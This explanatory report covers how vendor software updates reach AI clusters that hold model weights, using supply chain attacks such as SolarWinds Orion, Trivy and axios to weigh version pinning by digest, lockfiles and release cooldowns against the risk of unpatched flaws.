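# Controlling vendor updates into high-security AI clusters: pinning, staging and offline mirrors

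## How vendor software reaches the machines that hold model weights

An AI cluster is a large group of servers on a fast shared network that trains AI models or runs them for users. Most of the computation runs on accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Training produces a model's weights, the billions of numbers that encode its abilities. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer's restrictions, so the weights are among the most valuable things an AI company owns. A weight-holding system is any machine that stores a model's weights or can read them while training or serving the model.

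Much of the software on a machine that holds model weights comes from chip makers, server makers, Linux distributors and open-source projects. Each new version they release is outside code that will run next to the weights. An attacker who can alter a version before delivery does not need to break into the cluster, because the cluster's own administrators will install the altered code. To guard against this, operators can fix the exact version they install, wait before installing a new one, keep internal copies, review changes, rebuild programs from source, try an update on a few machines first, or carry it by hand to a network with no outside connection. Most of these measures delay updates, which leaves the cluster running longer with known flaws.

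### The layers and their suppliers

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) describes the software of an AI data centre layer by layer. It is a draft that NIST, the US standards agency, released for comment in July 2026 as SP 800-239. The table below takes most of its examples from the draft and adds the usual supplier and delivery channel for each.

| Layer | Example | Who ships updates | Usual channel |
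|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Management controller, boot firmware, network card | Server maker or chip maker | Image file from the vendor's support site |
| Operating system | Ubuntu Linux | Canonical | Canonical's signed package repository |
| Accelerator driver and toolkit | NVIDIA driver, CUDA | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's package repository, or ready-made container images |
| Scheduling and orchestration | Slurm, Kubernetes | SchedMD; the Kubernetes project | Source archives and Linux packages; the project's package and container repositories |
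| Training framework | PyTorch | The PyTorch project | The public Python Package Index (PyPI), or the project's own download server |
| Large-model training library | Megatron Core | NVIDIA | GitHub and PyPI |

Firmware is software stored on a device itself, and it starts and controls the device before the operating system loads. Some firmware runs on the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on each server's motherboard. Administrators use this controller to monitor and restart the server remotely and to install firmware updates, so it is both a target and a delivery route. The driver lets the operating system use the accelerator. A container image bundles a program with most of the other software it needs. Slurm and Kubernetes decide which job runs on which machines, and engineers use PyTorch to build and train models.

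The lower layers of the stack have the widest powers, and malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system. Malicious code at the top of the stack is also dangerous. PyTorch runs in the process that has the weights in memory, so malicious code in it could read them without gaining further privileges. So could malicious code in the packages PyTorch needs to run, or in those packages' own dependencies (transitive dependencies), many of which the cluster's engineers never explicitly chose. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* puts the codebases of leading AI labs at up to billions of lines and calls for audits of both the components and the dependencies between them.

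NVIDIA also appears in the table several times. It ships the driver, the toolkit and a training library, and makes firmware and network hardware. An attacker inside such a vendor might reach a cluster through several layers, though that depends on how far the vendor separates its build systems.

Guo and Tomlinson sort supply chain threats into three groups: tampered hardware, tampered software, and poisoned datasets or pre-trained models. Their software examples are a malicious dependency that reached PyTorch users in December 2022 and a criminal group, NullBulge, that poisoned code repositories on GitHub and Hugging Face in 2024. They blame the field's mix of proprietary and open-source packages and its rapid adoption of new ones. They recommend general measures, namely monitoring, continuous authentication, hardware that verifies software before it runs, and human approval for critical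 actions, but give no procedure for admitting a vendor's update. They leave the data centre's wider supply chain to a separate initiative.

### Old flaws and poisoned releases

Updating a cluster's software can remove one danger and introduce another. Old software may contain a flaw that lets an attacker take control, and updating removes the flaw when the vendor has already fixed it in a newer version. But an update can also install a poisoned release, which is a version of genuine software that arrives through its normal channel but contains malicious code added by an attacker.

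In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how attackers might steal a model, the American research organisation RAND (2024) lists attacks through known software flaws. The study's examples show how long such flaws can stay useful to attackers. Between 2015 and 2018, the SamSam ransomware got into systems through flaws that researchers had identified between 2010 and 2012. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had existed for more than two years.

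Delaying an update increases the risk from known flaws but reduces the risk from poisoned releases. Once a flaw is public, more attackers learn to use it over time. A poisoned release is most dangerous on the day it appears, when nobody has examined it, and becomes easier to judge as other users run it and researchers take it apart. An administrator who installs every update within the hour has almost no exposure to old flaws but the greatest possible exposure to poisoned releases, and one who never updates has the reverse. Every control on updates trades one risk against the other. Vendors make this trade harder by shipping security fixes and new features in the same file, so customers cannot take the fixes without the features.

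The case for installing updates instantly is weaker for a well-isolated system that holds model weights than for an office laptop. To exploit a flaw, an attacker must get input to the flawed program, which is difficult if the machine has no outside connection. Isolation does not keep out a poisoned release, because the owner carries it in. Fast updates still have some value, since an insider or an attacker with a foothold on a neighbouring machine can still exploit the flaw.

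### SolarWinds Orion

The best-documented software release poisoned by a state is a 2020 update to Orion, a program from the Texas company SolarWinds that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Normally, an update starts as source code that developers keep in a repository. A build server compiles the source into a program. The vendor then signs the program with a secret key, which lets customers check that the file came from the vendor and has not changed since signing. Customers download the file, and their machines verify the signature and install the program.

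The attackers entered at the build stage. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, from January 2021, dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, published some months later, moved that date back, reporting that the attackers had had access to the company's development environment and email for at least nine months before October 2019. That October, they inserted test changes into an Orion release to see whether the method worked.

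On 20 February 2020 the attackers began the real insertion. Their tool, which investigators call SUNSPOT, ran on the build system and checked every second for a running compiler process, according to SecurityWeek's report on CrowdStrike's analysis, *SUNSPOT*. When the process was building Orion, the tool replaced one source file with a version containing a hidden back door, SUNBURST. It then restored the original file, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. SolarWinds found no modification in its source repository, so reviewing the code there would not have revealed the back door.

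SolarWinds then signed the result as it signed everything else. The update came from the company's own servers with a valid SolarWinds certificate, and SANS Institute's *What You Need to Know About the SolarWinds Supply Chain Attack* judged that nobody had stolen the certificate. The signature correctly identified the file's origin but did not show what had happened on the build server before signing.

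According to the first technical report on the back door, now on Google Cloud's site, it lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation, then fetched commands that could transfer and execute files. A customer who watched the update on a test machine for a few days could easily have seen nothing odd.

The poisoned versions went out between March and June 2020, and in June the attackers removed their code from the build environment. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December, 296 days after the first insertion. Earlier, a customer had reported suspicious activity that SolarWinds now thinks may have been SUNBURST. The company investigated with the customer and two outside security firms but did not find the cause.

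In their *Joint Statement*, the FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA (2021) attributed the operation to an actor "likely Russian in origin" and believed its purpose was intelligence gathering. They counted about 18,000 affected customers, of whom a much smaller number, including fewer than ten US government agencies, had suffered follow-up intrusions. SecurityWeek reported that the US government later counted nine federal agencies and roughly 100 companies, while SolarWinds estimated from a sample of internet address lookups that fewer than 100 customers were hacked through SUNBURST. On any of these counts, the attackers exploited their access to well under 1% of recipients.

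If the attackers had ransacked all 18,000 networks, somebody would probably have caught them sooner. A state that poisoned an accelerator driver to steal a model could show the same restraint and leave nearly every other customer alone, so those customers' good experience with the new version would be weak evidence that it was safe.

### Security levels and the SL5 draft

How much of this a cluster should be able to withstand depends on who is likely to attack it. RAND's study defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, SL2 professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 the standard operations of leading state agencies, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The requirements for outside software tighten with each level, from checking a program's reputation before adopting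 it at SL1 to getting nearly all software from the organisation itself or an extremely reliable source at SL5. RAND also recommends faster patching as the levels rise from SL1 to SL3, so it addresses the danger of unpatched flaws as well as that of untrustworthy software. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), version 0.1, came out in March 2026. The standard is designed around an air gap, meaning that the protected network has no connection to any outside network. That network contains weight enclaves, which are isolated parts for machines with direct access to protected weights. Everything in an enclave is denied by default, and a program may run only after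 it has been tested and cryptographically signed. Engineers may not write and run code interactively there. Experiments that have not passed full human review run elsewhere on the protected network, in confined environments with few privileges.

The draft prescribes staging isolation, in which all external data arrives in an area physically separate from the internal systems and stays there until it passes automated screening. Data that fails goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample.

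This architecture makes it much harder for a poisoned release to get in, but the draft does not settle how a vendor's update should pass through it. The screening rules are designed for adversarial content, such as poisoned training data or inputs that trick a model. They cover code chiefly as something an AI model might read, and they fit a chip maker's compiled driver poorly. The rule for approved software refers to a testing control, SA-11, but the Task Force's guidance for that control lists counterfeit detection, component origins, configuration settings and physical inspection, which apply mostly to hardware. Another control, SR-5(2), has "update" in its title and requires an assessment before an update, but its guidance covers only testing sample accelerators before acceptance. Accelerators must reject firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature, but Orion's poisoned update would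 have passed that check.

The draft does not specify how old a release should be before it is admitted, whether the cluster should install from internal copies, how soon a security fix must be in place, or who may expedite one. It also leaves each organisation to decide how often to review its list of approved programs. Appendix A lists two open questions on supply chain security, both about screening content for AI models. These omissions are partly due to scope, because Thiergart and colleagues confined this version to measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and expect a complete standard to build on existing government baselines. The Task Force also has a software security working group, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, so later versions may fill the gap.

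### Limits on outgoing bandwidth

In the draft, hardware at the boundary of each weight enclave caps the rate at which data can leave, a control that works even after a poisoned update has got in. RAND puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes. Copying one terabyte (8 × 10¹² bits) takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, but about 93 days under a cap of one megabit per second, which gives defenders time to notice the theft. The one-megabit figure is only an illustration, since Appendix A lists the actual thresholds as an open question.

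The SolarWinds attack provides some real-world support for limiting outbound traffic. Customers who had installed the compromised Orion software on a server without internet access were not harmed by it, because the back door could not contact its operators for instructions. Still, the experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about rate limits, with some considering them an extremely useful defence that causes little disruption to legitimate work and others considering them ineffective and seriously disruptive. Rate limiting also depends on the weights being far larger than the outputs the enclave needs to send, an assumption Thiergart and colleagues state explicitly. An attacker can reduce the time needed to steal the weights by compressing them. A cap sized for terabytes also doesn't protect small secrets such as encryption keys, which are a few dozen bytes long and would pass in a fraction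 of a second.

The cap does not help against sabotage, because sabotage does not need to send anything out and attackers can write their instructions into the update beforehand. Malicious code in a driver or numerical library could delete saved copies of a model, disable accelerators on a chosen date, or make small errors in the arithmetic of a training run. Such errors might be very hard to recognise as sabotage. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in large AI data centres fails daily, sometimes hourly, and that defective chips can return wrong results without any error message. Engineers who found a training run going wrong would therefore have good reason to suspect the chips first.

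## Pinning software by version, tag and cryptographic digest

Measures for keeping a poisoned release out of a cluster work only if the machines install the same file that people checked. They often install a different one, because engineers usually give an installer a name, which it looks up again each time it runs. Two runs a week apart can therefore fetch different code. A pin prevents this by allowing only one named version or one exact file. The strictest kind uses a digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents with a cryptographic hash function. Changing a single character of the file changes the digest.

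Installers download files from registries, which are servers that store the published versions of many packages. The table lists four ways to name a piece of software and what an attacker needs to change the result.

| Name given | Example | What the installer fetches | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version range | `^1.2.0` | The newest version from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0 | Permission to publish one new version |
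| Exact version | `1.2.0` | Whatever file the registry supplies as 1.2.0 | Power to replace or add a file for 1.2.0, at the registry or on the way from it |
| Mutable tag | `latest` or `v4` | Whatever the tag points to at that moment | Permission to move the tag |
| Digest | `sha256:2cf2…` | Only a file whose contents give that digest | A different file with the same digest, or write access to the customer's own list of digests |

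If projects accept a range of versions, an attacker who has stolen a maintainer's publishing credentials only has to release a slightly higher version number, and every project whose range includes it will install it at the next build. Pinning an exact version prevents this but leaves the customer dependent on the registry. Maintainers move a tag such as "latest" with each release, and a tag such as "v4" can also move, although it looks like a version number. Pinning a digest lets the customer's own machine check the software, so control of the registry no longer helps the attacker.

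### A Python lockfile

A lockfile lists every package an application needs, including transitive dependencies, with an exact version and usually a digest for each. The standard installer for Python packages is pip, and pip's *Secure installs*, a page of its documentation, gives this entry for an imaginary package:

```
FooProject == 1.2 \
  --hash=sha256:2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824 \
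  --hash=sha256:486ea46224d1bb4fb680f34f7c9ad96a8f24ec88be73ea8e5a6c65260e9cb8a7
```

The long strings are the SHA-256 digests of the words "hello" and "world". Each is 256 bits long, written as 64 hexadecimal digits. The digest of "Hello", with a capital letter, begins 185f8db3 and looks nothing like the digest of "hello". An entry can have several digests because a publisher may offer one version as several files, such as one for each type of processor.

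*Use "pip install" safely*, a programmer's guide from 2023, recommends installing from such a list with three extra options:

```
python -m pip install --require-hashes --no-deps --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
```

pip reads the list and stops if any entry lacks a digest or an exact version (a file path or web address will do instead of a version). One unchecked package would be enough to let malicious code in. It then downloads each file, computes the digest and stops if the result matches none of those in the entry. If an attacker publishes FooProject 1.3, pip ignores it. If the attacker replaces the file for 1.2, pip downloads the replacement and refuses to install it. The `--no-deps` option restricts pip to the packages on the list. Without it, pip looks up what each package needs and stops with an error if it finds a dependency that the list doesn't cover.

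PyPI supplies a digest with every download, but pip uses it only to detect damaged files. An attacker who could replace a file on the server could also replace its digest, so pip requires a digest that the customer has stored locally. It accepts digests made with SHA-256 or stronger functions, though for historical reasons it still accepts a weaker MD5 digest in a URL.

An operator can weaken these checks without noticing. Version 26.2 of pip added a flag, `--no-require-hashes`, that limits checking to packages that have digests. The newer Python installer uv limits checking in the same way unless the operator passes `--require-hashes`, according to its source code on docs.rs.

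### A container image by tag and by digest

Trivy is a program from the company Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. On 22 March 2026 an attacker with stolen credentials uploaded two malicious Trivy images to Docker Hub, a large public registry of container images, where they stayed for about ten hours. GitHub's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), the security advisory on the attack, warned that anyone who had pulled the "latest" tag in that time might have received one of them. An operator might run this command every night:

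```
docker pull aquasec/trivy:latest
```

When Docker pulls the "latest" tag, the registry returns a manifest, a short file that lists the image's layers (archives of its files) with a digest for each. Docker downloads the layers and checks them against the manifest. On the night of the attack, all these checks would have succeeded because the attacker had also supplied the manifest. The only visible sign would have been an unfamiliar digest in the command's output.

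To pull by digest, the operator puts the digest of an approved manifest in place of the tag:

```
docker pull aquasec/trivy@sha256:<64 hexadecimal digits>
```

When the command includes a digest, Docker computes the digest of the manifest it receives and stops if the two differ. The manifest contains the digests of the layers, so this one digest fixes the whole image. If the image has versions for several processor types, the digest fixes a list of manifests, one per type. If the registry has deleted the image, the command fails and Docker doesn't substitute another.

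GitHub counted users as unaffected if they had referred to Trivy images by digest. Socket, a security company that investigated the malicious images, found no evidence that older images had been altered, but warned that Docker Hub tags can change, so a tag's name doesn't guarantee which image a user will get.

### Moved tags on GitHub Actions

In 2025 and 2026, attackers repeatedly moved tags on GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts to build, test and publish software whenever developers change the code. An action is a ready-made step for such a script, usually written by someone else. The scripts often have access to credentials for publishing packages, so a malicious action in one project can lead to poisoned releases of many others.

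In March 2025 an attacker took over `tj-actions/changed-files`, a GitHub Action that detects which files a proposed change touches. According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-30066*, the attacker pointed the tags from v1 to v45.0.7 at one malicious commit (a recorded state of a project's source code). More than 23,000 repositories were affected, according to a copy of the official advisory on ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software. The malicious code printed passwords and keys into build logs, and CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party GitHub Action, CVE-2025-30066* (2025) listed publishing tokens and private encryption keys among the exposed secrets.

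The attack on Trivy used the same technique. On 19 March 2026, three days before the Docker Hub uploads, the attacker moved 76 of the 77 tags of `trivy-action` and all seven of a companion action, `setup-trivy`. Build scripts that nobody had edited began to steal credentials. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) explains that the credential-stealing code ran before the real scan, so the jobs appeared to finish normally. CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer* points out that moving a tag leaves the release page, the tag's name and the publication dates unchanged.

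Other cases followed within months. In May, *actions-cool/issues-helper GitHub Action Compromised* (Sharma, 2026) reported that an attacker had moved every tag of that action. A similar attack in June affected several tags of another action, according to *codfish/semantic-release-action GitHub Action has been compromised* (Prabhu, 2026). In September, two compromised actions were re-enabled with their malicious tags still in place, which exposed thousands of repositories, according to *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud* (Zanki, 2026).

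Developers can avoid tags by pinning an action to a commit, whose 40-digit identifier is a digest of the code and its history. This protected most of the Trivy users who did it. However, versions of `trivy-action` from before 9 April 2025 called `setup-trivy` by tag, so users who had pinned one of those versions got a safe `trivy-action` that then fetched a malicious `setup-trivy`. *Tags move, so lock what your build pipeline runs* (Heaton, 2026) describes GitHub's remedy, a lockfile for Actions that records the exact commit of every action a project uses. It became generally available in October 2026.

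*GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) explains a further weakness of commit identifiers. Anyone can make a public copy of a project and add a commit to the copy, and GitHub will then deliver that commit under the original project's name. To build the malicious version 0.69.4, Trivy's attacker changed the project's build script so that a reference to one of GitHub's standard actions pointed to such an "imposter commit", which downloaded malicious source code from a lookalike web address. Anyone who pins a commit therefore has to check first that it belongs to a branch of the official project.

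### Rules against overwriting

Some registries forbid replacing published versions. npm, the main JavaScript registry, never lets a package reuse a version number. PyPI never accepts a second file with the same name, even after the owner deletes the first. However, PyPI has traditionally let maintainers add files to an existing version, for example to support another type of processor, and pip may then install the added file instead of the one it installed before. A lockfile with digests prevents this, but pinning an exact version number alone does not.

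GitHub offers an optional setting called immutable releases, which fixes a release's files and tag at publication. The maintainers of `trivy-action` enabled it on 4 March 2026, shortly before they published version 0.35.0, and that version's tag was the only one of the 77 that the attacker did not move. The setting did not protect the older tags, and it could not stop the attacker from publishing Trivy 0.69.4 as a new version. It also hindered the repairs, because GitHub treated the moved tags as immutable releases, so the maintainers could not recreate them and had to publish the old versions under new names.

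Such a rule protects customers only while the registry enforces it. An intruder inside the registry might bypass the rule, but could not alter a digest that a customer had already recorded elsewhere.

### Digests and signatures

A matching digest shows that a file has not changed since someone recorded the digest, and a valid signature shows that someone with the vendor's key signed it. Neither shows that the code is harmless. The compromised Orion update had a valid signature from SolarWinds, and a customer who had pinned it by digest would have installed the same back door on every new server.

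Trivy's malicious version 0.69.4 may well have been signed too, since GitHub lists a signature among that release's artefacts. For older copies, the advisory told users to check the signing date as well as the signature. The signatures on version 0.69.2 dated from 1 March, 18 days before the attack.

Operators have good reason to check both signatures and digests. A signature is most useful when a version is new and there is no earlier digest to compare it with, because it excludes files from anyone without the key. But a signature check also accepts every later version signed by the vendor, or by a thief with the vendor's key, while a digest check accepts only the version already pinned. Ubuntu's package system combines the two. Canonical signs an index containing the digest of every package, but the index changes with each update, so an operator who wants a fixed version still has to pin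 it. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which is another reason not to rely on signatures alone, although they did not name any algorithms.

### The npm pinning study

Many developers pin only their direct dependencies, the packages they chose themselves. They leave transitive dependencies floating, so the installer takes the newest version in a range. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, FSE 2025) tested how much protection this gives in npm.

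The researchers took 10,000 popular npm packages and 10,000 other JavaScript projects from GitHub, and made a second copy of each project's dependency list with every direct dependency pinned to the lowest version its range allowed. Using an undocumented npm option, they worked out what npm would have installed from each list on five dates, 90 days apart, between September 2022 and September 2023. The lists stayed the same across all five dates. They estimated the effect of pinning as the difference in results between the original and pinned lists. The table gives the averages over all projects and dates.

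| Average per project | Original list | Direct dependencies pinned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floating links (one package accepting new versions of another) | 432.35 | 427.83 | −1% |
| Automatic updates since the first date | 30.30 | 24.86 | −18% |
| Dependencies with known flaws | 2.13 | 2.70 | +27% |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 | +47% |
| Packages present in more than one version | 22.38 | 23.51 | +5% |

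A poisoned release could arrive unasked through the floating links, and pinning removed about one in a hundred of them. A regression on the same data showed that the effect depends on the size of the project. If a project installs *N* packages in total, pinning changes the natural logarithm of its number of floating links (plus one) by about −0.519 + 0.084 ln *N*. That means 23% fewer links for a project with 20 packages and 6% more for one with 1,000. The effect changes from a reduction to an increase at 498 packages, according to He and colleagues, and 26% of the GitHub projects were at least that large.

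Pinning has so little effect because developers control only a small part of what they install. The median GitHub project had 11 direct and 150 transitive dependencies, and the maintainers of other packages set the version ranges for the transitive ones.

In large projects, the increase comes from the way npm avoids duplicates. Suppose a project needs packages B and C, and B needs C at version 1.3 or later. If the project accepts any version of C from 1.2 up, npm can install one recent copy that serves both. If the project pins C at 1.2, npm has to install that version for the project and a newer one for B. The two copies may have different dependencies, each with a version range that an attacker could exploit.

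The evidence that pinning direct dependencies protects little seems stronger than the evidence that it does harm. The study counts links rather than packages, so if ten packages depend on the same eleventh without pinning it, the count rises by ten, although an attacker would need to compromise only one package. The estimates also assume that attackers pick packages at random and that developers never update a pin by hand, and He and colleagues warn that other registries may differ. Python's installers, on which AI clusters depend heavily, allow only one version of each package at a time. For such systems, He and colleagues expect pinning direct dependencies to bring a marginal benefit and no increase in exposure, but to cause more trouble when packages' requirements conflict.

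Despite its title, the paper advises application developers to pin all their dependencies in a lockfile and keep it with the source code, as 44% of the GitHub projects did. A cluster operator can follow this advice because the cluster runs finished applications. The advice doesn't work for library developers, because npm ignores a library's lockfile when somebody else installs the library.

For that reason, He and colleagues also propose a change to npm that would let a library pass its frozen dependencies on to its users. They simulated attacks on the 1,000 most influential packages in a network of about 1.57 million. With no defence, compromising one of these packages affected 1.93% of all npm downloads on average. If the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their direct dependencies and reviewed each update, this risk fell by 30%. If they could also pin transitive dependencies,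 it fell by 76%, and by 51% even if only 20 packages did so. These are best-case figures, because the simulated maintainers reviewed every update immediately and recognised all malicious code.

### What a complete lockfile still lets through

When someone first records a digest, there is nothing to compare it with. pip will print the digests of whatever it has just downloaded, which is a convenient way to start a list. An engineer who adopted Trivy 0.69.4 in the roughly three hours before its removal would have recorded the malware's digest, and every later check would have accepted the malware. Waiting before adopting a new version makes this less likely. An attacker who can edit the lockfile can also get malware accepted by replacing the digest, and a reviewer is unlikely to notice that a 64-digit string has changed.

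A digest also covers only the file itself, and some files download more code when they run. Python source packages can run arbitrary code during installation, so the command above includes `--only-binary :all:`, which restricts pip to ready-built packages that it can unpack without running a setup script. pip also warns against calling a package's old setup script directly, because the script will download any missing dependency without checking it. Users of `trivy-action` had a similar problem in March 2026. The action fetches and runs the Trivy program, and users who had asked for the "latest" version received the malicious one if they ran the action during those three hours. An installation machine with no internet access blocks such downloads, but not malicious code already inside the pinned file.

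Pinned versions become outdated and leave known flaws unfixed, so many projects use a bot that proposes each new version as soon as it appears. The bot takes the new digest from whatever the registry is offering. If a project automatically accepts proposals that pass its tests, a malicious release gets in almost as quickly as it would through a version range, because malware written to stay hidden will rarely make a test fail. GitHub now makes its own bot wait before proposing a new release, except for security updates (Ose and Steindler, 2026, *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*).

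## How long poisoned releases go undetected, and what waiting buys

A cooldown is a minimum age a release must reach before an operator's machines may install it. It works when someone else discovers the malicious code first, so its value depends on the detection window. The window runs from the publication of a poisoned release until someone publicly identifies it or the vendor or registry withdraws it.

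Known windows run from minutes to more than three years, so an average is not much use. A survival curve describes them better. Let *T* be the detection window, in days, of a poisoned release picked at random. Then

S(d) = P(T > d)

is the share of poisoned releases that nobody has detected d days after publication. A cooldown of d days stops the rest, which is a share of 1 − S(d). If 24 of 100 poisoned releases are still undetected after one day, then S(1) = 0.24 and a one-day cooldown stops 76 of them.

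This assumes that the installer enforces the rule without exceptions and that, before the wait ends, either the poisoned file is removed or the operator hears the warning. It also assumes that attackers do not change their methods as cooldowns become more common.

### Attacks that lasted hours

Much of the enthusiasm for cooldowns goes back to a November 2025 blog post by the security engineer William Woodruff. Brockmeier (2026), in *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, recounts that Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks on open-source software from 2024 and 2025. Eight had attack windows of less than a week. A 14-day cooldown would have stopped all but one, according to a passage that a critic quotes in *on dependency cooldowns* (2025). The exception was the back door in the compression library xz, which went undiscovered for five weeks. Woodruff estimated that cooldowns reduce exposure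 by 80–90%.

Ten cases is a very small sample, and at least one doesn't fit the argument. In the attack on `tj-actions/changed-files`, the attacker pointed existing tags at malicious code. A minimum age for new versions does not protect a project that already refers to an old tag, however quickly somebody notices the attack.

A cooldown is much better suited to the March 2026 attack on axios, a JavaScript library for making web requests that is downloaded more than 100 million times a week. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the lead maintainer's account. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing Slack workspace and arranged a video meeting. There, the maintainer saw a message that something on the computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the "missing item", which gave the attackers remote access to the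 computer and, through it, the npm account.

Attackers published axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on 31 March and a second poisoned version, 0.30.4, at about 01:00. Both pulled in a malicious helper package. Outsiders also detected the attack at about 01:00. Users began to report it on GitHub, but the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete the reports. Another axios developer contacted npm directly, and npm removed both versions at 03:15. Version 1.14.1 had been available for 2 hours and 54 minutes.

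Other recent attacks on npm and PyPI had similar exposure windows. The table draws on the maintainer's timeline, a running log of attacks in *Dependency cooldowns* (Schneider, 2026), and removal times in *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026).

| Package | Published | Window |
|---|---|---|
| eslint-config-prettier | July 2025 | Up to 2.5 days, where known |
| Nx | 26 August 2025 | 4–5 hours |
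| chalk and debug | September 2025 | Under a day |
| @ctrl/tinycolor (first Shai-Hulud worm) | September 2025 | Under a day |
| posthog-node (second Shai-Hulud wave) | 24 November 2025 | Under a day |
| axios | 31 March 2026 | 2 hours 54 minutes |
| TanStack (84 versions of 42 packages) | 11 May 2026 | Hours |
| durabletask (Microsoft, on PyPI) | 19 May 2026 | About 2 hours |

### Larger counts, old and new

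Santos-Grueiro's study gives the best recent estimates of S(d). It reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of genuine packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day cooldown 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

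The same study also covers 4,229 malicious versions of established npm packages listed in GitHub's security advisories from April 2023 to September 2026. GitHub had issued an advisory within one day for 76% of them, within seven days for 83%, within 30 days for 90% and within a year for more than 99%. S(1) is therefore 0.24, S(7) is 0.17 and S(30) is 0.10, a much longer tail than in the 12 attacks. Part of the tail is probably an artefact, because GitHub often publishes an advisory after npm has already removed the package. Tassio (2026), who also used GitHub's advisories, recommends a minimum release age of eight days.

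Older studies found that malicious packages went undetected for far longer. The malicious packages in *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), published between 2015 and 2019, were available for an average of 209 days before anyone reported them publicly. The median was 67 days and the maximum 1,216. In *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020), a fifth of the malware persisted for more than 400 days and had over 1,000 downloads.

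These figures are old, and they include more than poisoned releases of genuine packages. Many malicious packages are fakes named to resemble popular ones, and a fake with few users can go unnoticed for years. *CHASE* (2026) mentions one that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. A poisoned release of a genuine package reaches many more people at once, and the second of the 2020 studies found that popular packages tended to persist for fewer days. So the old averages don't show that a week's wait is useless against a poisoned release.

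### Attacks that lasted weeks or months

The best-known poisonings of commercial software took much longer to discover, and so did xz.

| Software | First poisoned release | Discovery | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| M.E.Doc | 14 April 2017 | 27 June 2017 | 74 days |
| CCleaner | 15 August 2017 | Clean version 12 September, public warning 18 September 2017 | 28 or 34 days |
| SolarWinds Orion | March 2020 | 12 December 2020 | Over 8 months |
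| 3CX desktop app (Windows) | March 2023 | 29 March 2023 | About 2–4 weeks |
| xz | 24 February 2024 | 29 March 2024 | 34 days |

Attackers put a back door into several updates of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and used it to launch NotPetya, destructive malware that spread far beyond Ukraine. More than two million computers received the poisoned version of CCleaner, a Windows cleanup program, but the attackers sent second-stage malware to only about 40, at technology and telecommunications companies. The attackers who compromised 3CX, which makes telephone software for businesses, were similarly selective. In the xz case, the attacker had spent years becoming a trusted maintainer of the project.

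The next table applies four cooldowns to each group of cases. xz appears twice, since it was one of Woodruff's ten.

| Cooldown | Santos-Grueiro's 41 releases | 4,229 npm versions, by advisory date | Woodruff's ten attacks | Five long cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 36 | 76% | Not reported | 0 |
| 7 days | 40 | 83% | 8 | 0 |
| 30 days | 40 | 90% | 9 | 1 or 2 |
| 180 days | 40 | Between 90% and just over 99% | 10 | 4 |

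A 30-day cooldown would have stopped 3CX but ended four days too early to stop xz. Even the 180-day cooldown would not have stopped Orion. For CCleaner, the result depends on when the operator downloads the file. An operator who waited until 14 September to download it would have received a clean replacement, but one who downloaded it on the first day and held it for 30 days would have installed the back door four days before the public warning.

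None of these columns is a representative sample. Woodruff chose prominent attacks. Santos-Grueiro's 12 incidents had to involve stolen credentials and have a public write-up, which excludes attacks by a malicious maintainer, as in xz, or by an intruder on a build server, as in SolarWinds. The five long cases were chosen because they are notorious, so "4 out of 5" is not an estimate of the rate among attacks in general. Releases from one campaign also tend to be stopped or missed together, and the census's 1,654 attacked packages come from only 33 incidents. The one-day cooldown would have fully stopped 10 of Santos-Grueiro's 12 incidents.

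The most serious bias affects every column: a poisoned release that nobody has found is on nobody's list. If a fraction *u* of all poisoned releases is still undiscovered, the true curve is

S_true(d) = u + (1 − u) × S_observed(d).

With the census figure S(7) = 0.17 and *u* = 0.1, S_true(7) is about 0.25, so a seven-day cooldown would stop 75% of poisoned releases rather than 83%. The true value of *u* is unknown, but the releases missing from the census are presumably the ones that are harder to detect.

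### Noisy thieves and quiet spies

A thief who wants as many passwords and keys as possible has to run malicious code on every machine that installs the package and send the stolen data out. In *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), 94.4% of newly found malicious PyPI packages acted during installation. Scanners check installation code, and thousands of victims can notice strange network traffic. A spy who wants one company's secrets can leave the code dormant everywhere else. The back doors in Orion and 3CX both waited before contacting their operators.

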